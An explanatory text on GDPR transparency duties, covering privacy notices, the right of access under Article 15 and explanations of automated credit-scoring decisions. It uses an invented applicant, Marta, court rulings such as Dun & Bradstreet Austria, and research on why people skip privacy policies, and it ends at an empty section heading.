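# Access to personal data, explanations of automated decisions and live views of data flows under the GDPR and similar laws

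## What companies must disclose, to whom and when

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, is the European Union's general law on the use of information about people, and has applied since 25 May 2018. It requires an organisation to have a legal ground before it collects, stores, shares or analyses such information, and gives people several ways to find out what the organisation does with information about them. Articles 12 to 15 contain most of the disclosure duties, and Article 22 adds rules for decisions made without human involvement. Before the articles, the GDPR has 173 recitals, which are numbered paragraphs explaining the reasons for the law. Courts use the recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals are not legally binding on their own.

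The GDPR covers public bodies as well as companies. It also applies to firms outside Europe, such as one in California, when they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. A separate directive covers police work. Purely private uses of personal data, such as a family address book, are exempt.

### Who owes information to whom

The "data subject" is the person the data is about. The "controller" is the company or body that decides why and how to use the data, and it owes the data subject information. A phone operator is the controller of its customers' records. A credit agency that collects payment histories and sells scores is also a controller, although the people in its files may never have dealt with it. A hosting firm that stores the operator's records on instruction is a "processor". It must help the operator answer people's requests, but the operator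 remains responsible for answering them.

Every member state has a supervisory authority, an independent public body that enforces data protection law and can demand any information it needs from a controller for an investigation. People can complain to the authority or go to court. A national court that is unsure how to interpret the GDPR can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretations bind national courts.

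The dispute behind the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) passed through all of these bodies. An Austrian mobile operator refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her unable to pay. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to tell her about the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order and lost in October 2019. It then gave her nothing further, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the court's decision, considered that she had already received enough information. CK then went to court, and the Vienna court hearing her case sent questions to the Court of Justice. The Court of Justice answered them in February 2025, more than five years after the agency had lost.

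### Personal data and profiling

Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. An identification number, location or online identifier is enough, even without a name, if it can identify someone directly or indirectly. The definition excludes truly anonymous information and data about companies or dead people.

Personal data can usefully be sorted into three groups by how the controller obtained them, although the GDPR has no such list. The person provides some data, such as the date of birth she types into an application form. The controller observes other data, such as a phone operator's records of when she makes calls and whether she pays her bills on time. It infers the rest, and the standard example is a credit score. Inferred data are easy to overlook because they exist only inside the company. The Court of Justice has held that the duty to inform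 also covers data a controller generates itself, and that if Dun & Bradstreet had never shown CK the credit profile it actually used, the remedy was access to that profile.

Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as health, reliability, movements or performance at work. For example, an agency's software profiles someone when it uses her age, address and payment record to calculate the probability that she will pay a phone bill. If a company then refuses her without human involvement, the refusal may also be an automated decision, meaning one that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on her.

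### Four moments of disclosure

A person could in principle learn about the use of her data at four points in time. The GDPR provides for three of them.

| Moment | Provisions | What sets it off | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data are put to use | Articles 13 and 14 | The controller obtains data | At collection, or within a month if the data come from elsewhere |
| On request | Article 15 | The person asks | One month, with up to two more for complex or numerous requests |
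| After an automated decision | Articles 15(1)(h) and 22(3), Recital 71 | The person asks for an explanation or contests the decision | As for any request |
| During processing | No right to a live view | | |

Marta, an invented customer, applies for a phone contract on an operator's website. The operator's system sends her details to a credit agency, whose system returns a score. A few seconds later the page displays a refusal, without any employee having looked at the application.

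The operator owed Marta a privacy notice when it collected her details. "Before processing" is a loose label for this timing, because collection already counts as processing. Article 13 of the GDPR lists what the notice must contain when the data come from the person herself: who the controller is, the purposes and legal basis, the recipients or categories of recipients, any transfer outside the EU, the storage period, and the person's rights. As the article is worded, the operator may give only a category of recipients, such as "credit agencies", without telling Marta which agency receives her data.

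Article 14 applies to the agency because it got its data from others, perhaps a mail-order shop and an address register. Its notice must also cover the categories of data and their source. The agency must give notice within one month, or sooner if it contacts Marta or passes her data on before then. If it obtains a payment record on Monday and discloses it to an operator on Tuesday, the notice is due by Tuesday. There are exceptions, including when informing people would take disproportionate effort or when a law expressly provides for the disclosure, so Marta may never have heard from the agency.

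If a controller uses automated decisions, both notices must include "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the significance and likely consequences for the person. From a good notice, Marta could learn that software weighs payment history and address, and that a low score leads to refusal. Because nobody has scored her application yet, she could not learn from the notice why the software would refuse her.

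After the refusal, she can send access requests to both the operator and the agency. Each must confirm whether it uses her data, give her a free copy, and add details similar to those in the notice but specific to her file. Suppose the agency's reply contains her date of birth, two addresses, her score, and an unpaid €60 bill that she does not recognise, with the mail-order shop listed as the source. She now knows far more than she could have learned from any notice, but the reply only shows her file at one moment and does not prove that the unpaid bill caused her low score.

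For that, Marta needs an explanation, which she can request as part of the same access request. Article 15(1)(h) repeats the notice articles' phrase about the logic involved word for word, but now there is a decision to explain. The Court of Justice read the phrase as a right to have the controller explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Marta should be able to understand which of her data went into the score, and perhaps how far a different payment record would have changed it. A bare formula would not be enough. If the agency objects that the answer would reveal a trade secret or someone else's data, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much she may see.

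Article 22(3) adds that she can put her side, contest the outcome and have a human look at the case. All this depends on whether the refusal legally counts as an automated decision. Lawyers also argued for years over whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, because the phrase "explanation of the decision" appears in Recital 71 but not in Article 22.

Marta had no right to watch her data move during the few seconds the page was loading. A controller must contact people unprompted in some cases, such as before it uses their data for a new purpose or after a security breach that puts them at high risk. But these are single messages and don't give people a live view of their data.

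The GDPR does not require companies to offer a live view of data flows, though two recitals come close to the idea. Recital 63 says a controller should, "where possible", be able to offer remote access to a secure system in which people see their data directly, which describes an online account more than a live feed. Recital 78 goes further and lists "enabling the data subject to monitor the data processing" among the measures a controller could build into its systems. Article 25, the binding provision on such measures, does not mention monitoring and gives pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes and keeping the key separately) as its example.

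### Where the data went, and why the answer was no

Marta has to find out who collected her data, who passed them on and who holds them now. She also has to find out why the application failed. Both questions fall under "transparency", but answering one may not answer the other.

A complete list of recipients would show a customer that a credit agency received her address, but not whether the address counted against her. If she were told that an unpaid bill lowered her score, she still would not know which other companies had bought the same record. CK knew which agency had assessed her, but not why she had been refused a contract costing €10 a month. The agency had sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court, that information showed her to have very good credit standing, so it did not explain the refusal.

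Live views of data flows show where data go. A monitor on Marta's phone could show the form being sent to the operator's server, but it could not observe the exchange between the operator and the agency, which runs from server to server. Even a perfect record of that traffic would not include the reasons for a decision.

### What disclosure is for

Recital 63 of the GDPR says that people have a right of access so that they can be aware of the processing of their data and verify that it is lawful. The Court of Justice adds that they must be able to check that their data are correct. It also treats access as the step that lets people use their other rights, including correction, erasure, objection and compensation, and Custers and Heijne (2022) likewise call it essential. For automated decisions, the Court names the more specific aim of letting people express their view and contest the result,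 which is hard to do without knowing the reasons.

What Marta can do depends on what she finds. If the €60 bill belongs to a stranger with a similar name, she can have it corrected, and the agency must then tell everyone who received the record, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the bill is hers but the shop had no legal ground for reporting it, she can demand erasure or complain to the authority. If the data are accurate and lawfully held but the score is still a poor guide to whether she pays, she has to contest the decision itself. She needs the reasoning only in this last case, since in the first two she mostly needs to know what is in the file and where it came from.

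People also use access requests for purposes other than data protection. Turki (2026) reports on netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus* that Uber drivers have used them to defend their rights as workers.

### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

These rights predate the GDPR by several decades. In the 1970s the United States developed "fair information practices", principles for handling records about people, but seriously applied them only to the federal government and credit reporting. Europe extended them to nearly all handling of personal data, as *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) describes.

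France's data protection law of January 1978 already contained the main elements of today's rules on automated decisions. It barred public bodies and companies from judging a person's conduct solely by an automated profile. It also gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated processing when the results were used against them.

In 1990 the European Commission proposed a data protection directive because it feared that diverging national laws would hinder trade within the common market. The EU adopted the directive in 1995. Article 12 gave people access to their data and "knowledge of the logic involved" in automated processing, at least for automated decisions. Article 15 gave them the right not to be subject to such decisions, with exceptions. In 2000 the EU included the rights to access and correct personal data in its Charter of Fundamental Rights,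 which became binding in 2009.

The GDPR changed the text of the law less than its reputation suggests. It added the word "meaningful" to the required information about the logic of automated decisions, and required that information in privacy notices as well as in replies to access requests. It also applies directly, whereas the 1995 directive needed a national law in each country to carry it out. The larger change was in enforcement. Hoofnagle and colleagues attribute poor compliance with the directive to its low fines. In 2017, for example, the French authority fined Facebook the maximum of €150,000. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of people's rights.

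The GDPR may soon change again. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus to amend the GDPR and other digital laws, and the member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that they backed simpler rules for answering "unfounded or excessive" requests and for informing people in some "low risk" situations. Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only when Parliament has agreed its own position, and in mid-November the amendments were still only proposals.

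## Privacy notices given in advance and their limits

People should receive a privacy notice early and without having to ask. Most people know it as the "privacy policy", a long page linked at the foot of a website or next to a sign-up button. Since the 2000s, researchers have found that hardly anyone reads it, and some argue that reading it would not help much.

### What a notice must contain

The GDPR lists the required items in Article 13, for data that come from the person, and in Article 14, for data from elsewhere.

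| Item | Article 13 | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Name and contact details of the controller, and contact details of its data protection officer if it has one | Yes | Yes |
| Purposes and legal basis | Yes | Yes |
| Recipients or categories of recipients | Yes | Yes |
| Transfers outside the EU and the safeguards for them | Yes | Yes |
| Storage period, or the criteria for setting it | Yes | Yes |
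| The person's rights, including the rights to withdraw consent and to complain to an authority | Yes | Yes |
| Automated decisions: that they take place, the logic involved, their significance and likely consequences | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the person has to supply the data, and what happens if she does not | Yes | No |
| Categories of data | No | Yes |
| Source of the data | No | Yes |

Article 13 does not require a notice to list the categories of data, presumably because people who fill in a form know what they typed. This reasoning is weaker for data a company observes, such as the times of a customer's calls. Article 14 requires the categories and the source because the person may not know that the file exists. According to Thomas Helbing's *Information to Be Provided Where Personal Data Have Not Been Obtained*, a lawyer's guide, the two articles otherwise differ mainly in timing and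 exceptions.

The notice is due at collection under Article 13 and within a month at most under Article 14. The Irish Data Protection Commission explains in *The right to be informed (transparency) (Article 13 & 14 GDPR)* that a further notice is required before data are used for a new purpose. A notice need not repeat what the person already knows, and national law can restrict the duty, for example to help prevent crime.

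Only the item on automated decisions concerns how a company reaches a result. The ICO, the UK regulator, paraphrases it in its checklist *What information you must supply under the GDPR* as information about "how decisions are made, the significance and the consequences". Marta's phone operator could add a consequence to the description of its scoring, such as that people it refuses can still buy prepaid credit, but every applicant would get the same paragraph.

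Article 12 also requires the text to be concise, intelligible and easy to find, and written in clear and plain language. A notice must therefore cover about ten items, some of them technical, in a text that a busy person can take in.

Much of the criticism of notices comes from the United States, where companies often also use notices to obtain consent. Under the "notice and choice" approach, a company posts a policy, and the law treats people who keep using the service or fail to opt out as having agreed. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* describes the newer state privacy laws as still largely based on that approach. The GDPR does not accept silence as consent, and it lets controllers rely on other legal grounds, such as the need to carry out a contract. The agency that scored Marta may never have asked for her consent, but it still owed her a notice. The argument that people do not really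 consent is therefore a stronger objection to American notices than to European ones, though evidence that people do not read or understand notices counts against both.

### Few people read them

The best-known figure for the burden of reading privacy policies comes from *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008). The paper multiplies two numbers to estimate how long an American would need to read, once a year, the policy of every website they visited.

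McDonald and Cranor first estimated how long it takes to read one privacy policy. They counted the words in the policies of 75 popular websites, which ranged from 144 to 7,669 words, and took 2,514 as the typical length. At 250 words a minute, a common reading speed for someone with a high school education, a policy of that length takes about ten minutes to read.

The number of sites was harder to find, because the audience-measurement firm Nielsen published only weekly and monthly counts. In March 2008 the average user visited 66 different sites at work and 119 at home, with some overlap. McDonald and Cranor multiplied the monthly counts by twelve and then reduced them to allow for repeat visits. To find the reduction for work, they compared four weeks of 25 sites each, or 100 in all, with the 66 different sites in the month, and so kept 66 percent. For home they kept 74 percent. This gave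 1,462 sites a year, and the full calculation is

1,462 policies × 10 minutes ≈ 244 hours a year,

or about 40 minutes a day. By comparison, the average American taxpayer spent about 26 hours on a federal income tax return in 2000. With shorter or longer policies and lower or higher site counts, the estimate runs from 181 to 304 hours. The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, which does not match its own table. Cranor was still using 244 in 2017, as Tkacik (2017), in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*, reported.

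The number of sites is the weakest part of the estimate. McDonald and Cranor assumed that the sites people visit overlap from month to month only as much as they do from week to week, but over a whole year people probably return to the same sites more often than that. Several sites may also share one policy. But if the true number were half as large, the total would still be 122 hours. McDonald and Cranor also asked people to search a policy for one simple fact instead of reading it through, which took about six minutes per policy, or 154 hours a year. Their estimate of the national cost, $781 billion, is less reliable because most of it comes from valuing each hour of reading at work at twice the average wage.

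All this describes the American web of 2008, before most people had smartphone apps and a decade before the GDPR applied. Reading the policies would take an estimated 244 hours, so even someone who cares about privacy can reasonably skip them.

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, tested how people treat privacy policies by inviting 543 participants to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The participants were undergraduates in a communications class, according to Sovern, in *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*. They could open the privacy policy or take a "quick join" option that accepted it unseen, and 74 percent took the quick option. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken about half an hour to read. In all, 97 percent agreed to the policy.

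Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch also planted strange clauses in NameDrop's terms of service, and 98 percent of the participants missed them. The clauses allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Everyone saw the terms of service, which were separate from the privacy policy, and spent 51 seconds on them on average. Because the 98 percent figure concerns terms of service, 74 percent is the figure to quote for privacy policies.

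Students signing up for an invented network may be less careful than people applying for a loan, but older adults were careless too. In *Older Adults and 'The Biggest Lie on the Internet'* (2022), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch repeated their experiment with 500 people aged 50 or over, and 77.6 percent accepted the privacy policy without opening it. This time the terms of service demanded a kidney or other "redundant organ", and 83.4 percent agreed.

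Scholars use the term "privacy paradox" for the apparent inconsistency of people who say they value privacy but click past privacy policies. One explanation is that these people do not care much about privacy. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, tested alternatives in an online field experiment designed to separate temptation from a rational response to uncertainty. The results pointed to uncertainty, as people could not tell how large the risk was and chose accordingly. If Cofone is right, more information about risk could change behaviour, but a policy that lists purposes and recipients contains little such information.

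A privacy notice can also mislead people who don't read it, because many people assume that having a notice means a company protects their data. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 52 percent of respondents wrongly believed that a company with a privacy policy keeps all the information it collects confidential. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) cites this survey among several studies with similar results.

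### Short notices leave out what matters

Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that shortening privacy notices cannot make them work, because of what she calls the "transparency paradox". A notice is meant to give people the facts that bear on their choice. If a company describes every data flow with all its conditions and exceptions, people will not understand the notice or even read it. A summary, however, omits details that could change someone's mind, such as who the company's business partners are, what they have promised and how they make data anonymous. Consent therefore needs both clear wording and full disclosure, which conflict in all but rare cases.

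Nissenbaum's main example is advertising based on people's browsing. Probably only a handful of experts could work out where the data go, and most website owners who sign contracts with advertising networks are not among them. Even a complete account would soon be out of date, because new firms and contracts keep changing the data flows.

Reardon, Egelman and colleagues describe app and website operators who assure users in their privacy policies that they share only "anonymous" or "deidentified" data. Brokers who receive the data resell them under the same label and treat the existence of the policy as proof of consent. A reader of the policy would have no reason to suspect that someone might link the data back to her.

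Patients sign consent forms for operations they only half understand, and few people think the forms worthless, so one could object that privacy notices can work too. Nissenbaum replies that medical consent works because patients trust the surgeon's training, the licensing boards, the professional codes and a system that has an interest in their recovery. Online, consent has much less of this support, so the individual agreement has to carry "the entire weight of expectation". Nissenbaum therefore wants the law to set rules for each area of life about which data may flow to whom, but concedes that notice and consent may be the best approach available until such rules exist.

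The paradox is strongest where many parties handle the data. Someone who only wants to know whether a shop sells addresses can get the answer from one true sentence. On reading time, McDonald and Cranor point out that a person who worries only about credit card theft can skip the policy of any site that does not take card numbers.

In most tests, shorter and simpler notices have helped people little. In a comparison led by McDonald in 2009, people could not reliably work out a company's practices from any of several formats, including a short standardised one. Ben-Shahar and Chilton found that simplifying a notice's wording had "essentially no effect" on comprehension or on people's willingness to disclose information. Solove cites both studies, along with a comparison of privacy policies from before and after the GDPR's plain-language requirement took effect, which found only "scant" improvement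 in readability.

### Would a careful reader be better off?

Solove (2013), in *La autogestión de la privacidad y el dilema del consentimiento*, the Spanish translation of *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, starts from the assumptions behind notice and consent. The law relies on people to read the notice, understand it, know enough to judge the risk and then decide sensibly. If any of these steps fails, their consent means little.

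Solove finds evidence against each step:

- Reading: in one survey, 4.5 percent of people said they always read website privacy notices, and another 14.1 percent said they often did.
- Understanding: in another, people answered only 30 percent of questions about the privacy of online transactions correctly.
- Expertise: judging whether a company will keep data safe requires knowledge of its encryption, its staff training and its contracts with suppliers. In the 2024 article Solove, after more than 25 years of studying privacy, admits to being unable to decide confidently whether to use a smart doorbell.
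- Judgement: people give up data for small immediate benefits, and they share more when they feel in control, even if the control is an illusion.

Solove then argues that even if these problems were fixed and everyone were informed and rational, consent would still fail because there are too many companies to deal with. Each notice may be reasonable on its own, but together they are too much, as when a student's teachers each assign a reasonable amount of reading for the same evening. The person also doesn't know about some of the companies that hold her data, so she cannot manage her dealings with them at all.

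She also cannot foresee how pieces of data will combine. A company might put together two harmless facts that she revealed a year apart and infer a third that she would never have disclosed. In Solove's version, she has given out 50,000 facts over ten years without harm, and then a newly written algorithm combines the next one with the old ones and reveals something damaging. She could never have weighed the harm of disclosing that last fact, because the method for exploiting it did not exist when she handed over the others.

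Privacy harms also tend to be small and to build up over time. Solove compares them to bee stings, because one is trivial but a thousand can kill. A person who decides about one company at a time never considers the total harm. She also doesn't consider how her decision affects others, such as the benefit to medical research if she shares her data.

Surveys and experiments support the claims about whether people read and understand notices, but the argument about combining data is a thought experiment, with no estimate of how often harmless facts add up to a harmful one. Credit scoring comes close to a real case, because an agency can use an address and a mail-order purchase record, which reveal little separately, to predict whether someone will pay a phone bill.

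Solove would keep consent, because a law that decided everything for people would take away choices that some of them value, such as trading data for a discount. In his 2013 essay, he recommends more rules about what companies may do with data, so that people need not become experts, just as they buy milk without studying food safety. In his 2024 article, he proposes "murky consent", which would give a company only a weak and revocable licence. The company would have to obtain consent properly, respect people's reasonable expectations, act loyally and avoid unreasonable risks. He considers the European requirement of active consent better than the American approach but still deeply flawed, partly because it produces so many requests that people give each one less thought. Corren, a legal scholar, proposes that regulators count the burden that consent places on individuals, as they already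 count the burden of regulation on firms.

### The notice comes before the decision

Better drafting cannot fully fix a privacy notice, even one that is short, complete and widely read, because the company writes it before drawing most of its conclusions about the person.

Marta was refused because of how the software weighs data and what her own file contains. A notice can describe the weighing in general terms, but it cannot mention an unpaid €60 bill in the agency's records, because the operator writes one text for all applicants before asking the agency about any of them. The agency may also change its scoring method after Marta reads the notice and before it scores her.

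Inferences raise the same problem. The GDPR requires a new notice when a controller adopts a new purpose, which partly answers Solove's complaint about timing. But a credit agency that starts predicting late payment from address changes is still assessing credit, so its purpose stays the same. Article 14 requires it to list the categories of data it holds, but it could accurately list "payment behaviour and address history" without revealing the new prediction.

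Solove sees this as a structural fault in the law, because people must decide at the time of collection, but the consequences appear only when someone uses the data. An English draft of the essay, quoted in barnoldlaw's *Privacy Self-Management* (2012), suggests moving the decision to the time of use. The law would ban some new uses as companies propose them and require fresh consent for others, and an agency might review the proposals. People would then know more about how their data would be used when they made the choice, but someone refused by an automated system would still need an explanation afterwards.

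### Other readers

Long notices can be worth keeping even if customers don't read them, because regulators, journalists and competitors can check what a company publishes about its data practices.

Privacy notices in the United States began as a voluntary practice in the 1990s. They gained legal force because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has since 1998 treated a broken promise in a notice as a deceptive trade practice. Customers who sued for breach of contract mostly failed, as Solove recounts, so without the FTC a company would have risked little by ignoring its own policy. The FTC even acted against a company with no privacy policy, Cartmanager, which supplied shopping-cart software to online stores and secretly rented out lists of their customers. According to McDonald and Cranor, the FTC argued that Cartmanager had violated the stores' promises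 not to sell customer data.

The privacy lawyer Mike Hintze, whom Solove quotes, defends long privacy notices because short ones leave out details and so reduce accountability. A regulator can check a stated storage period or a named recipient against the company's records, but can check much less when the notice says only "we keep your data as long as necessary". But a company that must keep its promises has a reason to promise little, which may be one cause of the vague language that critics complain about.

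Old versions of privacy notices matter too, because companies revise them often and the earlier wording disappears from their sites. Researchers writing on the Oxford Law Blogs used web archives to collect 861 versions of the terms of use of fifty large platforms, dating from 1999 to 2025. The collection contains about 6.87 million tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 8,000 per version, which is far more than most users will read. Researchers could build the same kind of record for privacy notices.

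European authorities are now examining privacy notices together. In October 2025, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's supervisory authorities, chose transparency as its joint topic for 2026 (EDPB, *Coordinated Enforcement Framework*). According to the EDPB's *CEF 2026* (2026), 25 authorities were to check controllers' compliance with Articles 12 to 14, either through formal enforcement or by gathering facts first. The Brandenburg authority in Germany picked recruitment agencies. The plan was to compare results in the second half of 2026 and then draft a joint report. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would relax the duty to inform people in some low-risk situations, which the member states support.

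Authorities have fined companies, including Uber in the Netherlands, for informing people poorly about the use of their data. Fines for this type of breach had reached €252 million by February 2025, according to Statista figures cited in Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB to probe into GDPR transparency and information obligations*. The total shows that authorities enforce the duty, but it doesn't measure how many unexamined notices are accurate.

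### Changing the timing and the form

Designers have tried to make notices useful by splitting them up. A layered notice puts the main points on a short first screen and links to the full text. A just-in-time notice appears just before the data are sent. On Marta's application form, a line beside the date-of-birth field could read "We send this to [agency name], a credit agency, which returns a score".

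*A Design Space for Effective Privacy Notices* (Schaub, Balebako and colleagues, 2015) classifies the options for designing a notice. A notice can appear at set-up, just in time, when the context changes, at regular intervals, continuously or on demand. It can appear on the device itself or elsewhere, such as a companion website or a sign in a public place. It can take the form of text, sound, vibration or code that software reads. It can block the user until she makes a choice, or let her carry on. For example, a phone's microphone indicator is a continuous notice that doesn't block the user.

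Layering eases the transparency paradox a little, because the details remain available to anyone who wants them. But the company still decides which details go on the first screen. Just-in-time notices are better timed, but they only work if the person is looking at a screen. When a mail-order shop reports an unpaid bill to a credit agency, the customer is not using either company's website. More prompts would also add to the fatigue that Solove describes.

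Privacy labels tell people how a product handles data at the point where they choose it. McDonald and Cranor explain the economic reasoning with the example of food. Shoppers cannot taste how much fat a product contains, even after eating it, so without a label they cannot compare products by fat content. A privacy label could let people compare how apps and devices handle data. Apple has required such labels in its App Store since late 2020, and OnLITE, a research prototype, is meant to help people without technical training compare the data practices of connected household devices.

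A privacy label only helps if it is accurate, and app developers write their own. In *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, Koch and colleagues (2022) recorded the traffic of 1,687 iPhone apps that they opened but did not interact with. At least 276 sent data that their labels did not declare. The real number could be higher, since many apps send more data once someone uses them. Privacy seals, an earlier shortcut, had a similar weakness. A 2003 study cited by McDonald and Cranor found that companies with a seal from the certifier TRUSTe typically had less protective policies than companies without one.

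Software could also read the full notice on the user's behalf. An early attempt was the Platform for Privacy Preferences, a standard for writing policies in a format that a browser could compare with the user's wishes. Popular browsers supported it, but by 2008 most users had not heard of it. Language models can read an ordinary policy in seconds, without a special format, and answer a question about it, which removes most of the reading time that McDonald and Cranor calculated. But a model can misread a clause, and if the company has written only "credit agencies", the model cannot find out from the notice which agency will receive Marta's data.

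## Asking a company for your data: the right of access step by step

Marta's privacy notice mentioned only "credit agencies". To learn which agency scored her, what it has on file and who reported the unpaid €60 bill, she has to ask. Article 15 of the GDPR obliges both the operator and the agency to answer her. She needs no lawyer and usually pays nothing. But researchers who sent such requests to many companies received many partial answers and sometimes none. The EU is now debating a change that would let companies refuse more requests.

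### Sending the request

Marta can ask by email, letter, web form or telephone, because the GDPR does not require a particular format. She does not have to mention Article 15. One sentence is enough, such as "Please send me a copy of all the data you hold about me and the names of everyone who has received it." She should use an address that the company publishes, because the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (2023) allow a company to ignore a request sent to a random address.

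The company then has to check that the request comes from the right person. It may ask for more proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts. If Marta writes from her customer account, her login is normally enough. The EDPB considers a copy of an identity card inappropriate in most cases. Such a copy can leak, and it proves little to a company that has never seen the original.

The credit agency has a harder job because Marta has no account there, so it has to find her by name, date of birth and address. If it matches too loosely, it may send her a stranger's bills, and if too strictly, it may miss records under an old address. The agency can therefore reasonably ask where she used to live.

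### The month that follows

If a company receives a request on 5 March, it must answer without undue delay, and by 5 April at the latest. If it doubts the requester's identity and promptly asks for proof, the EDPB lets it pause the deadline until the requester supplies it. For a complex request, or several at once, the company can take until 5 June, but it must tell the requester so and give reasons by 5 April. If it refuses, it must say so by 5 April and mention that the requester can complain to the supervisory authority or go to court.

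Meanwhile, staff search the customer database, billing records, call recordings, emails and any paper files kept in an organised system. They must include data that a processor, such as a hosting firm, stores for the company. A company that holds a lot of data about someone may ask her to narrow the request, as Recital 63 suggests. The EDPB thinks she should still get all of it if she wants it.

The company's reply must confirm whether it uses Marta's data, include a copy of the data, and explain what the company does with it. The explanation covers largely the same items as the privacy notice, but the company can't just paste in the notice if that notice is written for all customers and only partly applies to Marta.

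If she asks electronically, the company should normally answer in a common electronic format. It may charge a reasonable fee for further copies. It must protect other people, for instance by blacking out a neighbour's name in a complaint. It may also object that part of the answer is a trade secret. The GDPR does not let it withhold the whole reply for these reasons if it can remove the sensitive parts.

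### Names, copies, logs and reasons

Article 15 is short, and companies and their customers long disagreed about what it required. In 2023 the Court of Justice settled four of these disagreements.

Article 15 entitles people to know the "recipients or categories of recipient" of their data, and *RW v Österreichische Post* (C-154/21, January 2023) established that the person making the request chooses between them. RW had asked the Austrian postal company, which also sold data for marketing, who had received their data. The company first pointed to its website, then during the lawsuit listed types of customer, including mail-order firms, IT companies, charities and political parties. The Court ruled that a company must name the recipients if asked, unless it cannot identify them or can show that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. It reasoned that people need the names to ask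 recipients to correct or erase their data. Marta can therefore make the agency list every firm that has received the €60 bill, although a privacy notice may still mention only categories.

In *F.F. v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (C-487/21, May 2023), the Court decided what counts as a copy. CRIF, a credit agency, had sent someone a summary of the data it held, but the person wanted the emails and database extracts in which the data appeared. The Court held that a copy must reproduce all the data faithfully and intelligibly. The right applies to the data and not to documents as such, but the company must hand over extracts, or even whole documents, if the person needs them to understand the data and use their rights. A table with the line "payment default: yes" would probably fail this test if Marta could not tell which bill it referred to.

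*Pankki S* (C-579/21, June 2023) concerned access logs, the records of who opened a file and when. J.M., an employee and customer of a Finnish bank, learned that colleagues had looked at his customer data several times in late 2013. After the bank dismissed him, he asked who had looked, when and why. The Court gave him the dates and purposes of the searches but not the names, because employees who act on their employer's instructions are not "recipients". He could get the names only if he needed them to use his rights effectively, and even then the Court would weigh the employees' rights against his. The ruling also confirmed that a request made after the GDPR took effect can cover earlier uses of data.

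In *FT v DW* (C-307/22, October 2023), a German patient suspected a dentist of making mistakes and wanted a copy of the medical records as possible evidence. The dentist demanded payment, as German law allowed. The Court held that the patient did not have to give a reason and that the first copy is free, even if the purpose has nothing to do with data protection. National law cannot make patients pay for that copy to protect a dentist's finances. The patient was also entitled to full copies of documents in the file where extracts would not be enough to understand the data.

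The dentist's patient openly wanted material for a claim, and the Court did not object. The ruling is therefore the main obstacle for any company that refuses access by arguing that the person's real purpose is to prepare a lawsuit.

### Scores, labels and opinions

Since personal data include inferences, Marta can ask for her score as well as the date of birth she typed in. The EDPB's guidelines expressly include credit scores, health assessment results and the output of recommendation systems. If the agency has filed her under "frequent mover, elevated risk", it has to disclose that label. The separate right to data portability in Article 20, which lets people take data from one service to another, would not give her the label because it covers only data that the person provided.

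The Court's older case law is less clear about written assessments. In *YS and Others* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits asked for an internal memo in which an official had analysed their cases. The Court treated the facts about the applicants as personal data, but not the legal analysis. In *Nowak* (2017), it decided that an exam candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them were both the candidate's personal data. Both judgments interpreted the 1995 directive. One way to reconcile them is that an examiner's comment evaluates the candidate, while legal analysis applies rules to facts, and the applicant could not usefully "correct" it like a mistake in the file.

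In credit scoring, the right of access therefore covers the agency's conclusion that Marta is likely to pay late, but not the general knowledge behind it, such as the statistical finding that people who move often tend to pay late. Article 15 also does not give her a copy of the scoring model. Whether she can learn how the agency applied the model to her depends on the separate rule about the logic involved.

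People may also be unable to change an inference they can see. Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), argue that EU law gives people much weaker control over what companies conclude about them than over the data they provide. Marta would find it much harder to show that a 38 percent risk of late payment is "inaccurate" than to show that a bill is not hers, because the estimate could have been reasonable even if she pays on time.

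### If the company does not answer

Marta can complain free of charge to the supervisory authority where she lives, where she works or where she thinks the breach took place. The authority can order the company to comply and can fine it. If she hears nothing about the progress or outcome within three months, she can take the authority to court. She can also sue the company without complaining first, and claim compensation if the breach has harmed her.

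Some of these procedures take years, which is too slow for someone who needs the data to reverse a refusal next week. In January 2019 noyb, an Austrian organisation that brings privacy cases, complained that Spotify and seven other streaming services had answered access requests badly. The Swedish authority fined Spotify 58 million kronor, about €5 million, in June 2023 because it had not explained clearly enough how it used people's data. CK, the woman denied a €10 contract by an Austrian operator, also waited for years after the first decision went in her favour.

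### How real requests fare

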